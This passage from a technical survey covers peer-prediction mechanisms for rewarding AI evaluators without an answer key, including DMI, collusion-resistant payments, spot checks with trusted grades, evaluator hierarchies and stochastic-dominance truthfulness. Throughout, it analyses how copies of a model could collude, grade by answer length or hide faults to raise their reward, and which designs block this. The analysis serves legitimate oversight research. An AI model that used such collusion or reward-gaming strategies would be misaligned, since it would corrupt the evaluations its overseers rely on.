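For this calculation, the designer doesn't need to know the evaluators' beliefs, and the evaluators don't need to share a prior. This is a large improvement on peer scoring by stated types, which can reward lying if the designer gets those beliefs wrong.

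The product rule also lets a designer rank evaluators without an answer key. Kong shows that if at least three evaluators are informative and their errors are independent given the true quality, the difference between two evaluators' expected rewards is proportional to the difference in how well each tracks the truth. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are unlikely to meet the independence condition.

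### What dominance leaves open

Inverting every grade earns as much as honesty, whatever the peer does, so it is a dominant strategy too. If one evaluator is honest and the other inverts, each still expects 0.09, but the designer who releases an item only when both report a pass gets half of the decisions wrong. DMI therefore fails to achieve even full implementation in dominant strategies, unless the designer has some other way to tell which label is which.

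When the designer doesn't know the prior, as with the Bayesian Truth Serum, the mechanism can't always distinguish honest grading from relabeling, such as swapping pass and fail. Evaluators that honestly grade a batch where 70% of signals are passes send the same reports as evaluators that swap their grades on the mirror-image batch, where 30% are passes. Kong and Schoenebeck regard relabeling as a minor threat, since it seems unnatural and takes as much work as honest grading.

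The second gap is babbling, where the peer's reports don't depend on its signals. In that case x′ − y′ is zero and every strategy earns 0, so two evaluators that always say "pass" are in equilibrium and the designer releases everything. Secure implementation rules out this outcome, which makes it a stronger guarantee than dominant truthfulness. Dominant truthfulness still improves on agreement pay, because babbling is now the worst-paid equilibrium. Two copies that changed strategy together could earn at most 0.09 each, as long as they graded each item on their signals alone.

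The formula suggests that training on this reward would push an evaluator with x = 0.6 and y = 0.4 towards honesty, because any small step in that direction raises the reward. To reach inversion, the evaluator would have to pass through x = y, where the reward is zero. But the push is weak for an evaluator that is barely better than chance, and it disappears if the peer babbles.

The theorem doesn't cover a case that is more worrying for AI evaluators. Kong mentions work by Gao and colleagues on low-effort signals, such as the first letter of a question, which participants can agree to use without reading the rest. Suppose two copies of a model pass every long answer and fail every short one, and half the answers are long. They always agree, the determinant of their joint distribution is 0.25, and four items earn each of them 0.25 on average, almost three times the honest reward. The proof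 assumes that an evaluator sees nothing but its signal. When evaluators can see something else, such as length, the mechanism rewards them for whatever their reports have in common, which needn't be quality.

### Strategies that look across the batch

Kong's proof also assumes that an evaluator applies the same strategy to every item separately. A model that receives the whole batch in one prompt can instead coordinate its grades across items, for instance by never giving every item a failing grade. In *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, Frongillo (2026) examines which of Kong's results still hold when evaluators can coordinate in this way.

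Honesty remains a best reply if the peers still treat each item separately. With four pass/fail items, a group's expected determinant is zero unless the evaluator saw one pass and one fail in that group and reports one of each. In the running example, the expected determinant is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if the evaluator reports the two grades correctly and −0.6 if it swaps them. When the evaluator saw one pass and one fail in both groups, it earns 0.36 on average by reporting honestly or by swapping the grades in both groups, and −0.36 by swapping them in only one. Both groups are mixed in this way in a quarter of batches, so honest reporting earns an average of 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09 over all batches, as before.

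In the other three quarters, every set of reports scores 0 on average. An evaluator that sees the whole batch can recognise these cases and misreport without lowering its average score. With three or more grades, it can also relabel the grades differently in the two groups, provided both relabelings are even permutations or both are odd.

Honesty is no longer dominant if the peer also chooses its reports for the batch as a whole. In Frongillo's counterexample, two evaluators always see the same thing, and each scores 1/4 if both are honest. If both ignore the items and report pass, fail, pass, fail, each scores 1. An honest evaluator whose peer reports this pattern scores 0 on average.

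Evaluators can also gain from less blatant strategies. Suppose both evaluators in the running example grade on a curve: they report honestly when a group contains one pass and one fail, and otherwise pass the first item and fail the second. They agree on 82% of groups, the expected determinant is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, and each earns 0.41. Kong's mechanism gives each evaluator the items in its own random order, which breaks patterns tied to position. Two copies of a model could still coordinate by sorting the items by length. A simpler safeguard for language models is to grade each item in a separate call, so that the model never sees the others.

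### Signals finer than the grades

An evaluator usually notices more than it can put into a pass/fail verdict, so it has to choose a threshold for passing. Frongillo and colleagues showed how this threshold drifts when evaluators are paid for agreement, and found the drift less destructive under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism and DMI. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, if the signals meet suitable conditions, the informative threshold is stable and the uninformative ones are not. DMI behaves similarly. But there is often only one informative threshold, and the distribution of signals determines it, so the designer can't choose how strict the evaluators should be.

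For pass/fail reports, the determinant equals the covariance between the two evaluators' verdicts. An evaluator that treats each item separately therefore does best by saying "pass" whenever its signal implies that its peer is more likely than usual to say "pass".

That brings back the problem of flaws that others miss. Suppose an evaluator sees no flaw in 50% of items, an obvious flaw in 40% and a subtle flaw in 10%, and its peer passes 80%, 20% and 90% of these respectively. The peer passes 57% of items overall, so it is more likely than usual to pass an item with a subtle flaw. Over four items, the evaluator earns 0.053 on average if it fails every flawed item, but 0.088 if it passes the ones with subtle flaws. Kong's theorem doesn't apply because this evaluator has three signals and only two grades.

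### How few items are enough

Four items is close to the theoretical minimum. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues prove in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) that with three or fewer, any payment that averages zero for independent reports and never rewards garbling must average zero for all reports. Dasgupta and Ghosh can use fewer items because they don't require honesty to be a dominant strategy.

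For pass/fail grades, the expected payment is a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of items. It must be zero when the reports are independent, and it can't be negative, since an evaluator could always get zero by reporting at random. The determinant is zero exactly when the reports are independent, and it changes sign there. If the determinant were a factor of the payment only once, the payment would be negative on one side, so the determinant's square must be a factor. That square has degree four, so the mechanism needs at least four items.

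With four or five items, DMI is therefore the only option, up to a constant multiple. With five, the payment could include one more factor, but relabeling the grades must not change the payment, so that factor must be constant. With six items there are alternatives, including one that multiplies squared DMI by a bonus that grows as either evaluator's grades become more lopsided. Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, had already constructed a family of such payments and found that DMI may not be the best of them for making evaluators work hard.

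A payment that is right on average can be far off in a single batch. With four items, two honest evaluators get nothing 88% of the time and occasionally get −1. The reward has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Aznag and colleagues show that the best way to reduce this variance for a fixed number of items is to average the payment over all the ways of splitting them. In the running example, averaging over the three ways to split four items into pairs cuts the variance by about 40%. Aznag and colleagues also describe a payment that needs fewer than three items on average, but the number is random and a particular batch may need many more.

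In *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, Kong (2026) proves that two evaluators with n grades each need a minimum of 2n items, which DMI achieves. The main results have a machine-checked proof in the language Lean. Ten items are enough in principle for a five-point scale. In practice the reward would almost always be zero, because with five items per group, a determinant is nonzero only if each evaluator uses every grade exactly once. Even for two evaluators that always agree and use all five grades equally often, this happens in both groups about once in 680 batches. On a ten-point scale with twenty items, it happens about once in 7.6 million batches.

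With three or more grades, some informative evaluators also have an expected payment of zero. Suppose a grade of "medium" gives an evaluator the same information about its peer's grade as a coin toss between "low" and "high" would. The reports are still dependent, but one row of the joint distribution is a weighted sum of the other two, so the determinant is zero. Kong proves that when the scales have equal length, every payment of this kind has the same flaw, because its expected value always contains the squared determinant as a factor.

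### When the scales differ

Kong's 2026 paper shows that giving the sharper evaluator a longer scale can't solve the subtle-flaw problem. If the number of items is fixed, independent reports earn zero and garbling never raises the expected reward, then an evaluator with more grades than its peer must have an expected reward of zero for every possible distribution of signals. An evaluator that grades on five stars, paired with one that grades pass/fail, would have no incentive to choose one report over another. The pass/fail evaluator can still have such an incentive with as few as four items.

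The key step in the proof concerns an evaluator that never uses one of its grades. Suppose it can report low, medium or high but never reports medium, and its peer reports pass or fail. If it relabeled a small random share of its lows as medium, its expected reward would stay the same, because it could undo the change and neither step can raise the reward. Now suppose the mediums coincide with the peer's passes slightly more or less often than the remaining lows do. Relabeling them as low restores the original reports in either case and can't raise the reward, so the reward before relabeling must have been at least as high as the original. The random split is therefore a minimum, so the slope of the expected reward there is zero.

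If the reward is smooth right up to the boundary, where no mediums remain, the slope must still be zero there. The same holds for shifts between high and medium, and hence for shifts between high and low. We can therefore gradually change the evaluator's highs to lows without changing the reward, until it reports "low" for every item. That earns zero, so the original reward was also zero.

The best-informed possible evaluator would know its peer's verdict exactly and need only two of its three grades to report it, so it would leave one grade unused and score zero. Any other evaluator's reports are a garbled version of these, and garbling never raises the score, so no evaluator can score above zero.

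This argument applies to every payment based on a fixed number of items, because polynomials are smooth everywhere. It doesn't apply to Shannon's mutual information, whose slope jumps from zero to a positive number at the point where a grade disappears. Mutual information can therefore reward evaluators with different scales. However, it can't be estimated without bias from a fixed number of items.

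A designer could instead accept protection against fewer kinds of lying. Kong gives a four-item payment for grading scales of any length, based on the squared distance between the joint distribution of reports and the distribution that independent reports would produce. Honest evaluators earn a positive amount whenever their signals are dependent, and an evaluator can't raise that amount by relabeling grades at random or ignoring its signal. It can sometimes raise it by merging grades, as in Kong's example, where two of an evaluator's three grades predict the peer's verdict equally well and reporting both as the same grade raises its expected reward from 1/12 to 1/9.

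## Ruling out dishonest equilibria with spot checks and coupled rewards

If rewards depend only on evaluators' reports, and those reports are chosen from a finite list, there is always an equilibrium in which evaluators ignore what they saw. A designer who wants honesty to be the only equilibrium must therefore assume some limit on how evaluators coordinate, or use something besides their reports, such as a few trusted grades.

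### Payments against several peers

Jurca and Faltings begin with evaluators who can only agree, before seeing the item, on one deterministic strategy that they all follow. Their example is about customers reviewing a plumber, but the numbers work equally well for a pass/fail panel. 80% of items are good, and evaluators see a pass on 90% of good items and 15% of bad ones. Four evaluators grade each item, and each one's reward depends on how many of the other three say "pass". The designer, who knows all these probabilities, solves a linear program for the smallest rewards that make honesty at least 1 point better than lying and ensure that no other shared strategy is an equilibrium. Their formula gives the following rewards.

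| Passes among the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator says pass | tiny | 0 | 6.29 | 0 |
| Evaluator says fail | 0 | 12.37 | 0 | tiny |

If the other three evaluators always say "pass", an evaluator earns slightly more by saying "fail", so "always pass" is not an equilibrium, nor, for the same reason, is "always fail". The gap between the two large rewards removes the equilibrium in which every evaluator reports the opposite of its judgment. The mechanism needs at least four evaluators because "pass" must earn more when a certain number of the others say "pass", "fail" must earn more when a smaller number do, and the others must be split in both cases.

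An honest evaluator earns 1.82 points on average, compared with 1.15 under the smallest rewards designed without considering collusion. If the designer only needs honesty to earn more than any other shared equilibrium, the honest evaluator's average falls to about 1.30.

The guarantee no longer holds when evaluators can use different strategies. Suppose three of them always report "pass" and the fourth always reports "fail". Each of the three then earns 6.29, more than three times the honest reward, and the fourth would lose its tiny payment by switching. Jurca and Faltings prove that every scheme of this kind has such an equilibrium. The proof starts from a count of "pass" reports at which "pass" pays better than "fail", and has just enough evaluators always report "pass" to produce that count. If one of the others would also earn more by reporting "pass", it switches, and this step repeats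 until no one else would gain by switching. The result is an equilibrium, reached at the latest when everybody reports "pass".

Evaluators can also earn more by reporting at random than by being honest. If each says "pass" with probability 0.663 regardless of what it saw, both reports have the same expected reward, about 2.8. Jurca and Faltings leave out random strategies because they think people are unlikely to use them. That reason is weaker for language models, which normally sample their answers.

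The designer can do better if some evaluators are sure to be honest, even without knowing which ones. With two honest evaluators out of four, rewards averaging about 1.25 make honesty the best strategy for each of the other two, whatever the other does. No rewards can do this once colluders outnumber honest evaluators, because the colluders can then offset anything the honest ones report. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, protection cost almost nothing while fewer than a third of the evaluators colluded, and the cost rose exponentially beyond that.

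Jurca and Faltings also state that a single honest evaluator makes honesty the only equilibrium for three colluders if the tiny payments in the table go to unanimous panels instead. This doesn't seem right, because if the three always report "pass", each earns 6.29 whenever the honest evaluator reports "fail", and none of them could earn anything by switching to "fail".

A different scheme does work with one honest report, and it suits copies of a model that share a single goal. Suppose one party controls every other report on the panel and wants the largest total reward. The designer treats the number of passes among those reports as a forecast of the honest report and sets the total reward with a proper scoring rule. The party then does best by reporting the true number of passes. The cost rises steeply once the party controls more than half of the panel. If all the evaluators can communicate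 after seeing the item, no scheme gives them a strict incentive to be honest, because each then knows what the others will report, regardless of its own signal.

### Comparing some grades with a trusted one

Like the determinant mechanism, the payments above rely on the assumption that evaluators can't coordinate on an easy-to-spot cue such as an answer's length. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) drop this assumption in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*.

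They prove that no mechanism that works without knowing how signals are distributed can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward. The proof swaps two signals, such as an item's quality and its length. Take any two patterns of signals that the mechanism can elicit, and suppose evaluators are rewarded at least as much for reporting pattern A as for reporting pattern B. Now consider items where quality follows pattern B and length follows pattern A. Because rewards depend only on reports, evaluators get at least as much for reporting length as for reporting quality. If reading takes effort and checking the length doesn't, every evaluator strictly prefers the equilibrium in which everyone reports length. This holds even if the two patterns are identical.

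A designer can break the tie between honest and dishonest equilibria by getting trusted grades for a random share of the items. On those items, the evaluator's reward depends on how well its grade matches the trusted one, and on the rest it gets a flat amount. Gao and colleagues correct for chance agreement as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, but compare the evaluator with the trusted grader instead of a peer.

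Suppose a trusted grader agrees with an honest evaluator on 80% of items, as a peer did in the pass/fail example, and the effort of reading an item is equivalent to losing 0.03 points. An honest evaluator again scores 0.3 on a checked item, and one that grades by length scores 0 if length is unrelated to quality. Reading is worth the effort if the checking rate p satisfies 0.3p > 0.03, so the designer has to check just over 10% of items. If longer answers tend to be better and grading by length scores 0.2, the required rate rises to 30%.

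Since no evaluator's reward depends on another's report, honesty is dominant, and copies of one model gain nothing by coordinating.

Gao and colleagues prove that replacing flat pay on unchecked items with peer prediction never lowers the required checking rate if, without checks or effort costs, grading by the easy cue is an equilibrium that pays better than honesty. Suppose the designer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism on unchecked items, and half the answers are long. Evaluators who all grade by length agree every time and earn 0.5 per unchecked item. Honest evaluators earn 0.3 on every item, checked or not, minus 0.03 for effort. Honesty is the better-paid equilibrium only if 0.27 > 0.5(1 − p), which requires checking more than 46% of items. To remove the length equilibrium, the designer would have to check more than 66%, because an evaluator that reads the answers while the others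 grade by length also loses its reward for agreeing with them.

Gao and colleagues verify the condition for every mechanism of this type that they knew of in 2016, under minor assumptions about the scoring. The determinant mechanism came later but appears to meet the condition, since grading by length earned higher rewards than honest grading there too. The comparison considers only the use of trusted grades, so it doesn't cover a designer who also wants to keep rewards small.

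### Checking the rarer grade more often

The designer can further reduce the number of trusted grades needed by making the checking rate depend on the grade the evaluator reports. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2020) finds the optimal way to do this for pass/fail grades. In its model, reading costs an evaluator c, and the evaluator earns R if the designer checks it and its grade matches the trusted one, and nothing otherwise.

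If passes are the commoner grade, the optimal rates are

- (c/R) / (P(fail | fail) − P(fail)) for an evaluator that says "pass", and
- (c/R) / (P(pass | pass) − P(pass)) for one that says "fail".

Here P(fail | fail) is the probability that one grader sees a fail given that another did.

In one of their examples, 80% of items are good, all graders are right 90% of the time, and R is 25 times c. The designer has to check 50% of reports if the rate is fixed, but only 10% of passes and 29% of fails if the rate can depend on the report.

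Fails need a higher check rate than passes because an evaluator can earn a reward only when it is checked. A trusted grader passes 74% of items, so at equal rates a lazy evaluator would always say "pass". Checking 10.2% of passes and 28.9% of fails makes the two lazy strategies equally good. In units of the cost of reading, "always pass" earns 0.102 × 0.74 × 25 = 1.88, and "always fail" earns 0.289 × 0.26 × 25 = 1.88. An honest evaluator earns 2.88 and spends 1 on reading, so it also nets 1.88. These rates are the minimum, and slightly higher ones make honesty strictly better.

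When three honest evaluators grade each item, the designer needs a trusted grade for 18% of items instead of 50%. The figure rises with more evaluators because at least one is more likely to say "fail", but with ten it is still less than half the fixed rate.

When a fail triggers a check, the designer has to avoid comparing the trusted grade with passes on the same item, even though this would require no extra grading. Comparing them would give more chances to earn rewards to lazy evaluators who pass everything, and Zarkoob and colleagues prove that the designer would then need more trusted grades overall.

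The proof that the rates are optimal starts with only the cases where everyone else is lazy, and finds the lowest rates at which one evaluator would still read. These rates don't depend on what the others report, so an evaluator has the same incentives when the others do read, and honesty is dominant. No scheme that makes honesty dominant can use lower rates, because it must also get an evaluator to read when everyone else is lazy.

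The result covers only two grades, and the designer has to know how common each one is and how accurate the graders are. The fixed rate also depends on both, but getting the rarer grade wrong would do more damage here.

### A hierarchy under one trusted grader

With a fixed checking rate, the number of trusted grades grows in proportion to the number of evaluators. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2016) keeps this number constant by arranging evaluators in a tree with a trusted supervisor at the top. The supervisor grades one item in common with each evaluator on the level below. Each of those evaluators does the same with several evaluators on the next level, and so on. An evaluator doesn't know which item it shares with its superior, and it receives a penalty C if the two disagree on that item.

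With ten evaluators under each superior, four levels hold 11,110 evaluators, and the supervisor still grades only ten items.

The size of the penalty depends on how hard it is to be accurate. Let f(e) be the effort it takes to get the error rate on an item down to e, and suppose the designer wants error rates below ε, which must be less than one half. If each evaluator grades k items, the condition is

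C ≥ k|f′(ε)| / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose f(e) = 0.01/e and the target is 10%. The slope of f at 0.1 is −1, so with ten items each, C must be at least 10/0.8 = 12.5. With the same penalty and no hierarchy, the supervisor would have to check more than 80% of the evaluators (nearly 9,000) directly.

The proof works down the tree from the supervisor, which errs less than 10% of the time. An evaluator's error brings a penalty when the supervisor is right and might prevent one when the supervisor is wrong, so each extra percentage point of error raises the chance of a penalty by at least 0.8 points. At an error rate of 10% or more, the drop in expected penalties from working harder outweighs the extra effort, so the evaluator brings its error rate below 10%. It is then accurate enough to give the evaluators beneath it the same incentive, and the argument repeats at each level. Since each evaluator's incentives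 depend only on the levels above it, in every Nash equilibrium the evaluators at every level err less than 10% of the time.

Evaluators must know which level they are on. If they don't, and the supervisor directly checks fewer than half of them, all of them giving one fixed answer is an equilibrium, because each thinks its superior is probably another evaluator giving that answer. Knowing their level is enough for the reasoning to start at the top, with the evaluators the supervisor checks directly.

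The induction can fail for AI evaluators, though. It assumes that an evaluator's errors are independent of its superior's, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes go unpunished. Copies could also deviate together, for example if a top-level evaluator and everyone below it grade by length. Only the top-level evaluator then risks a penalty. It would gain by secretly reading the items, so this is not an equilibrium, but a group that cares about its total reward could accept one penalty to spare everyone else the effort of reading.

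### A threat the designer never carries out

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) study agents that report their own ability and want the highest possible grade. These agents could be models that each state their own accuracy. The designer can test any of them, but each test takes resources.

The main mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy when tests are exact. The designer picks a cutoff and gives that grade to everyone who reports less. The designer tests those who report more, with a probability that rises with the report. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and anyone caught lying gets 0. A report of 0.8 is then tested with probability (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8 = 37.5%. A model that falsely reports 0.8 has an expected grade of 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is no more than it would get by being honest. For the distribution of scores on the SAT,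 a US college admissions test, testing 20% of students keeps the average overstatement below 5% of the grade.

Their histogram mechanism needs no tests in equilibrium, but the designer must know exactly how many agents have each level of ability. The mechanism finds the highest level that more agents claim than actually have, then tests everyone who claimed that level and nobody else. An untested agent's reward is its reported level plus a small bonus. A tested agent gets the same bonus plus a proper score, chosen so that an honest agent's expected score is almost equal to its ability.

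Suppose five models have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. If all are honest, the number of models claiming each accuracy matches the number that have it, and the designer tests none. If one of the weakest claims 0.7, three models now claim 0.7 but only two have that accuracy, so the designer tests all three. With a bonus of 0.1 and a suitable score, the liar's expected grade falls from 0.600 to about 0.585.

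No other equilibrium exists. An agent never gains by understating, because that lowers its grade whether or not a test follows, so any lies in equilibrium must be overstatements. At the highest level that someone falsely claims, the agents who really belong there also claim it, since none of them understates and nobody falsely claims anything higher. The level therefore has too many claimants, so the designer tests them, and the liar would do better to be honest.

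However, honesty isn't a dominant strategy. If one of the 0.7 models claims 0.9, the designer tests only the models claiming 0.9. A 0.5 model can then claim 0.7 in its place without being tested.

Meir and colleagues call this a toy mechanism and think a designer is unlikely to have an exact histogram. If the designer believes that three models have an accuracy of 0.7 when only two do, a model with an accuracy of 0.5 can safely claim the extra place. The incentive in the example is also only 0.015 of a grade. The mechanism elicits what agents know about themselves when they all want high grades. It doesn't directly help with evaluators that grade one another's work and care only about their reward, although a known share of good items might serve a similar purpose there.

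### Coupled rewards

Bergemann and colleagues describe a scheme that uses no trusted grades. Two agents observe the true state θ, and each takes a numerical action. In our setting, the agents are evaluators, their actions are grades, and θ is the item's true quality. The designer wants both grades to equal θ, but evaluator i most wants its own grade to be θ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is its bias. Its utility from a grade aᵢ is −(aᵢ − θ − bᵢ)², and the designer's loss is the sum of the two grades' squared errors.

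The designer doesn't know the evaluators' biases, b₁ and b₂, but knows the function f that relates them, b₂ = f(b₁). This function is continuous and strictly decreasing, with f(0) = 0, so the evaluators are biased in opposite directions. Each can work out the other's bias from its own.

The rewards depend only on the difference between the grades, D = a₂ − a₁. Let g be the function that recovers b₁ from b₂ − b₁ along the curve, and let η be a small positive number that the designer chooses. The rewards are

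r₁(D) = 2η ∫ g(s) ds + D²/2,

r₂(D) = −2η ∫ (g(s) + s) ds + D²/2,

with both integrals running from 0 to D/η.

On the curve b₂ = −b₁, g(s) is −s/2, and both rewards reduce to a penalty of (1/η − 1)D²/2. With η = 0.1, the penalty is 4.5D². Suppose the biases are +1 and −1. Without the penalty, one grade is 1 too high and the other 1 too low, for a loss of 2. With the penalty, the grades are θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1, and the loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The first evaluator would gain 1.8 points per unit by moving up towards its favourite grade, but its penalty would grow at 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 points per unit, so it has no incentive to move. Halving η cuts the loss to a quarter.

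Paying evaluators for agreement usually lets them settle on any common grade. Here they can't, because each still cares where its own grade lies relative to the truth. If both gave θ + 0.5, the second evaluator's incentive to lower its grade would be stronger than the first's incentive to raise it, and the two incentives balance only around θ. If the evaluators cared only about their reward, any common grade would be an equilibrium.

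The equilibrium is unique because each evaluator's payoff is strictly concave in its own grade. In the example, the evaluator's utility contributes −2 to the second derivative and the penalty contributes −9, so the evaluator has exactly one best reply, even to a peer that randomizes. In general, the term D²/2 adds 1 to the second derivative, which isn't enough to cancel the −2, and the integrals can only make it more negative because f is decreasing. Each best reply then satisfies a first-order condition. Subtracting one condition from the other gives D/η = b₂ − b₁, so only one difference between the grades is possible, and the conditions then determine both grades.

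The equilibrium is not in dominant strategies. If the second evaluator always reported θ + 5, the first would do best to report about θ + 4.3. But if both repeatedly adjust to each other, their distance from equilibrium shrinks by 18% a round when η is 0.1. It shrinks by only 2% when η is 0.01, so a more accurate scheme may take longer to train.

The single equilibrium is accurate because the designer knows the curve. The table shows what happens if the designer uses the penalty for b₂ = −b₁ when the biases may lie elsewhere.

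| Biases | Errors in the two grades | Loss with the penalty | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.02 | 2 |
| +1 and −0.5 | +0.325 and +0.175 | 0.136 | 1.25 |
| +1 and +1 | +1 and +1 | 2 | 2 |

The penalty removes most of the disagreement but doesn't change the average bias. If the designer knew that the biases followed b₂ = −b₁/2, the general formula would reduce the loss for biases of +1 and −0.5 to 0.011. When both evaluators are biased the same way, as copies of one model probably would be, they already agree and the penalty has no effect. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the designer can't get an ideal result if any pair of biases is possible, and they leave the best way to couple rewards in that case as an open problem.

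The proof also works only if grades can take any value. Suppose the true quality is 6, the biases are +1 and −1, and the evaluators must give whole numbers. With the penalty of 4.5D², the evaluators are in equilibrium if both give a 5, both give a 6 or both give a 7. When both give a 7, the second evaluator would gain 3 points of utility by moving to 6 but lose 4.5 to the penalty. The loss at 7 is 2, no better than without the scheme. Lowering η makes the problem worse. At η = 0.01, the penalty for differing by one grade is 49.5, and every grade from 0 to 10 is an equilibrium if both evaluators give it.

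## When an evaluator's utility is not linear in its score

The peer-scoring guarantees so far, including the one for the determinant mechanism, concern average scores. Honesty earns the highest average, so it is the best strategy for an evaluator that values every extra point equally. But many evaluators value some points more than others. A student who marks classmates' work may care only about the letter grade their marking score earns, and an evaluator that will be dropped from a panel if its score falls below a threshold mainly wants to stay above it.

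AI training often makes utility nonlinear in the score too. Qiu and colleagues use peer prediction to train language models as well as to evaluate them, and a training method need not use the raw score. Some methods clip large scores, and some keep only the outputs that score above a threshold. Preference-based methods record only which of two outputs scored higher, so a margin of 0.1 counts as much as a margin of 10.

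### Clearing every bar

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, look for a guarantee that holds for any utility that rises with the score. One score distribution first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every possible bar. A mechanism is stochastically dominant truthful, or SD-truthful, if honesty has this advantage over every other strategy when the peers are honest:

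Pr(S(honest) ≥ t) ≥ Pr(S(other) ≥ t) for every number t.

Josef Hadar and William Russell showed in 1969 that this condition holds exactly when honesty gives at least as high an expected utility as lying for every increasing utility function. If a lie reaches some score threshold more often than honesty does, an evaluator rewarded only for reaching that threshold will prefer the lie. If no such lie exists, honesty is best for every threshold, and therefore for every increasing utility, because any such utility is a weighted sum of rewards for reaching single thresholds.

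SD-truthfulness does not rule out equilibria in which everyone says "pass", because it only covers the case where an evaluator's peers are honest. It also allows ties, so a flat reward of 1 for every report satisfies it.

### Three ways to reward agreement

Output agreement is SD-truthful if the signals are self-dominating, meaning that an evaluator's own signal is its best guess of its peer's. This is the same condition that makes honesty an equilibrium, because the score on one item is 0 or 1, so the strategy with the highest average score is also the one most likely to score 1. But self-dominance often doesn't hold for rare grades. Suppose each evaluator sees a fail on 10% of items, and both see one on 5%. When one evaluator sees a fail, the chance that its peer did too is only 50%, so the evaluator has no reason to report "fail" rather than "pass".

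The peer truth serum, which Goran Radanovic, Boi Faltings and Radu Jurca published in 2016, gives a higher score for agreeing on a rare grade. If a grade makes up a share R of all signals, a match on it scores 1/R. When 10% of signals are "fail" and 90% are "pass", a match on "fail" scores 10 and a match on "pass" scores 1.11. The serum requires only that signals be self-predicting, meaning that a peer is more likely to see a given grade when the evaluator saw it than when the evaluator saw something else. For pass/fail grades, this means that the signals are positively correlated.

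| Strategy | Chance of 10 | Chance of 1.11 | Chance of 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | 85% | 10% | 1.44 |
| Always pass | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| Always fail | 10% | 0% | 90% | 1 |

Honest grading has the highest average score, but "always fail" reaches the top score twice as often. An evaluator rewarded only for scores above 5 therefore prefers to fail everything without reading it. A training filter with the same threshold has the same bias. If it starts with equal numbers of honest and "always fail" grades, two thirds of the grades it keeps come from "always fail".

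Averaging scores over a batch doesn't fix this. With ten items and a required average score of 3, an evaluator that always reports "fail" reaches the threshold 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for an honest evaluator.

Comparing scores in pairs causes a different problem. Suppose a model sees a fail, and the training method scores both possible grades against the same peer and keeps the winner. The grade that matches the peer's wins, so if the peer is equally likely to say "fail" or "pass", each grade wins half the time. On average "fail" earns 5 points and "pass" only 0.56, but the comparison ignores how much each grade wins by, which reduces the serum to output agreement. If both evaluators saw a fail on only 4% of items instead of 5%, "pass" would win 60% of these comparisons, and training would push the model towards hiding faults.

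Correlated agreement, which Victor Shnayder and colleagues introduced in 2016, extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism to more than two grades. It counts two grades as agreeing if that pair occurs more often when two evaluators grade the same item than when they grade unrelated items. An evaluator gains a point if its grade on a bonus item agrees with its peer's grade on that item, and loses a point if its bonus-item grade also agrees with the peer's grade on a separate penalty item.

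For pass/fail grades, a single score of this kind is SD-truthful. In the original pass/fail example, where the evaluators agree on 80% of items, an honest evaluator scores 1 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.1, while one that always says "pass" scores each with probability 0.25. SD-truthfulness no longer holds when the designer averages many scores that reuse the same items. With two items, each serves once as the bonus and once as the penalty. The gains and losses of an evaluator that always says "pass" then cancel, so it is certain to score 0. An honest evaluator scores 1 with probability 0.32 but −1 with probability 0.02. If a negative score means removal from the panel, always saying "pass" is the safe choice. The determinant mechanism has the same weakness, since its reward can also be negative for an honest evaluator but never for one that always says "pass".

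With three grades, even a single correlated-agreement score can fail. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which always reporting the same grade scores 1 about 25% of the time, while honest reporting does so only 23% of the time.

### Turning scores into lotteries

If honesty earns the highest average score under a mechanism with bounded scores, the designer can make the mechanism SD-truthful by replacing the score with a lottery. The evaluator gets 1 with probability

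(S − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

and 0 otherwise. Only two results are now possible, so the strategy with the highest average score also has the best chance of clearing the only bar that matters. In the peer truth serum example, the probability of winning is a tenth of the average score: 14.4% for honesty and 10% for either constant report. Miller and colleagues had already suggested lotteries for risk-averse evaluators.

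A lottery also fixes the pairwise comparison. When the model sees a fail, "fail" now beats "pass" 50% of the time and loses 6% of the time. The rest are ties, which the training method can discard.

A single lottery makes the final score noisy, because an evaluator that grades 100 items receives either 0 or 1, whatever its average was. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the items into separate groups, run a lottery for each group and average the results. They prove that the average of independent, identically distributed scores is SD-truthful exactly when each score is. The result requires the designer to use each item in only one group, and the evaluator to apply the same strategy to each item separately.

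Under the peer truth serum, each item can be its own group. A match on "fail" then earns 1 for certain, while a match on "pass" earns 1 with a probability of one in nine. Most of the evaluator's correct passes therefore earn nothing, and the share that earn nothing grows as fails become rarer. Correlated agreement needs two items per group. With pass/fail grades, it works without the lottery as long as no item appears twice.

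### Enforced agreement

The same paper introduces enforced agreement, a mechanism for pass/fail grades that avoids lotteries. Before the evaluator reports, the designer fixes how many passes and fails to score. If the evaluator reports too many passes, the designer changes randomly chosen passes to fails until the counts are right, and vice versa. The score is the share of items on which the adjusted grades match the peer's.

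Suppose the designer in the rare-fault example fixes the totals at one fail and nine passes, and the evaluator sees two fails and eight passes. If the evaluator reports honestly, the designer turns one fail into a pass. The remaining fail and the altered report each match with probability 0.5, and the eight original passes each match with probability 0.944, so the expected number of matches is 8.56.

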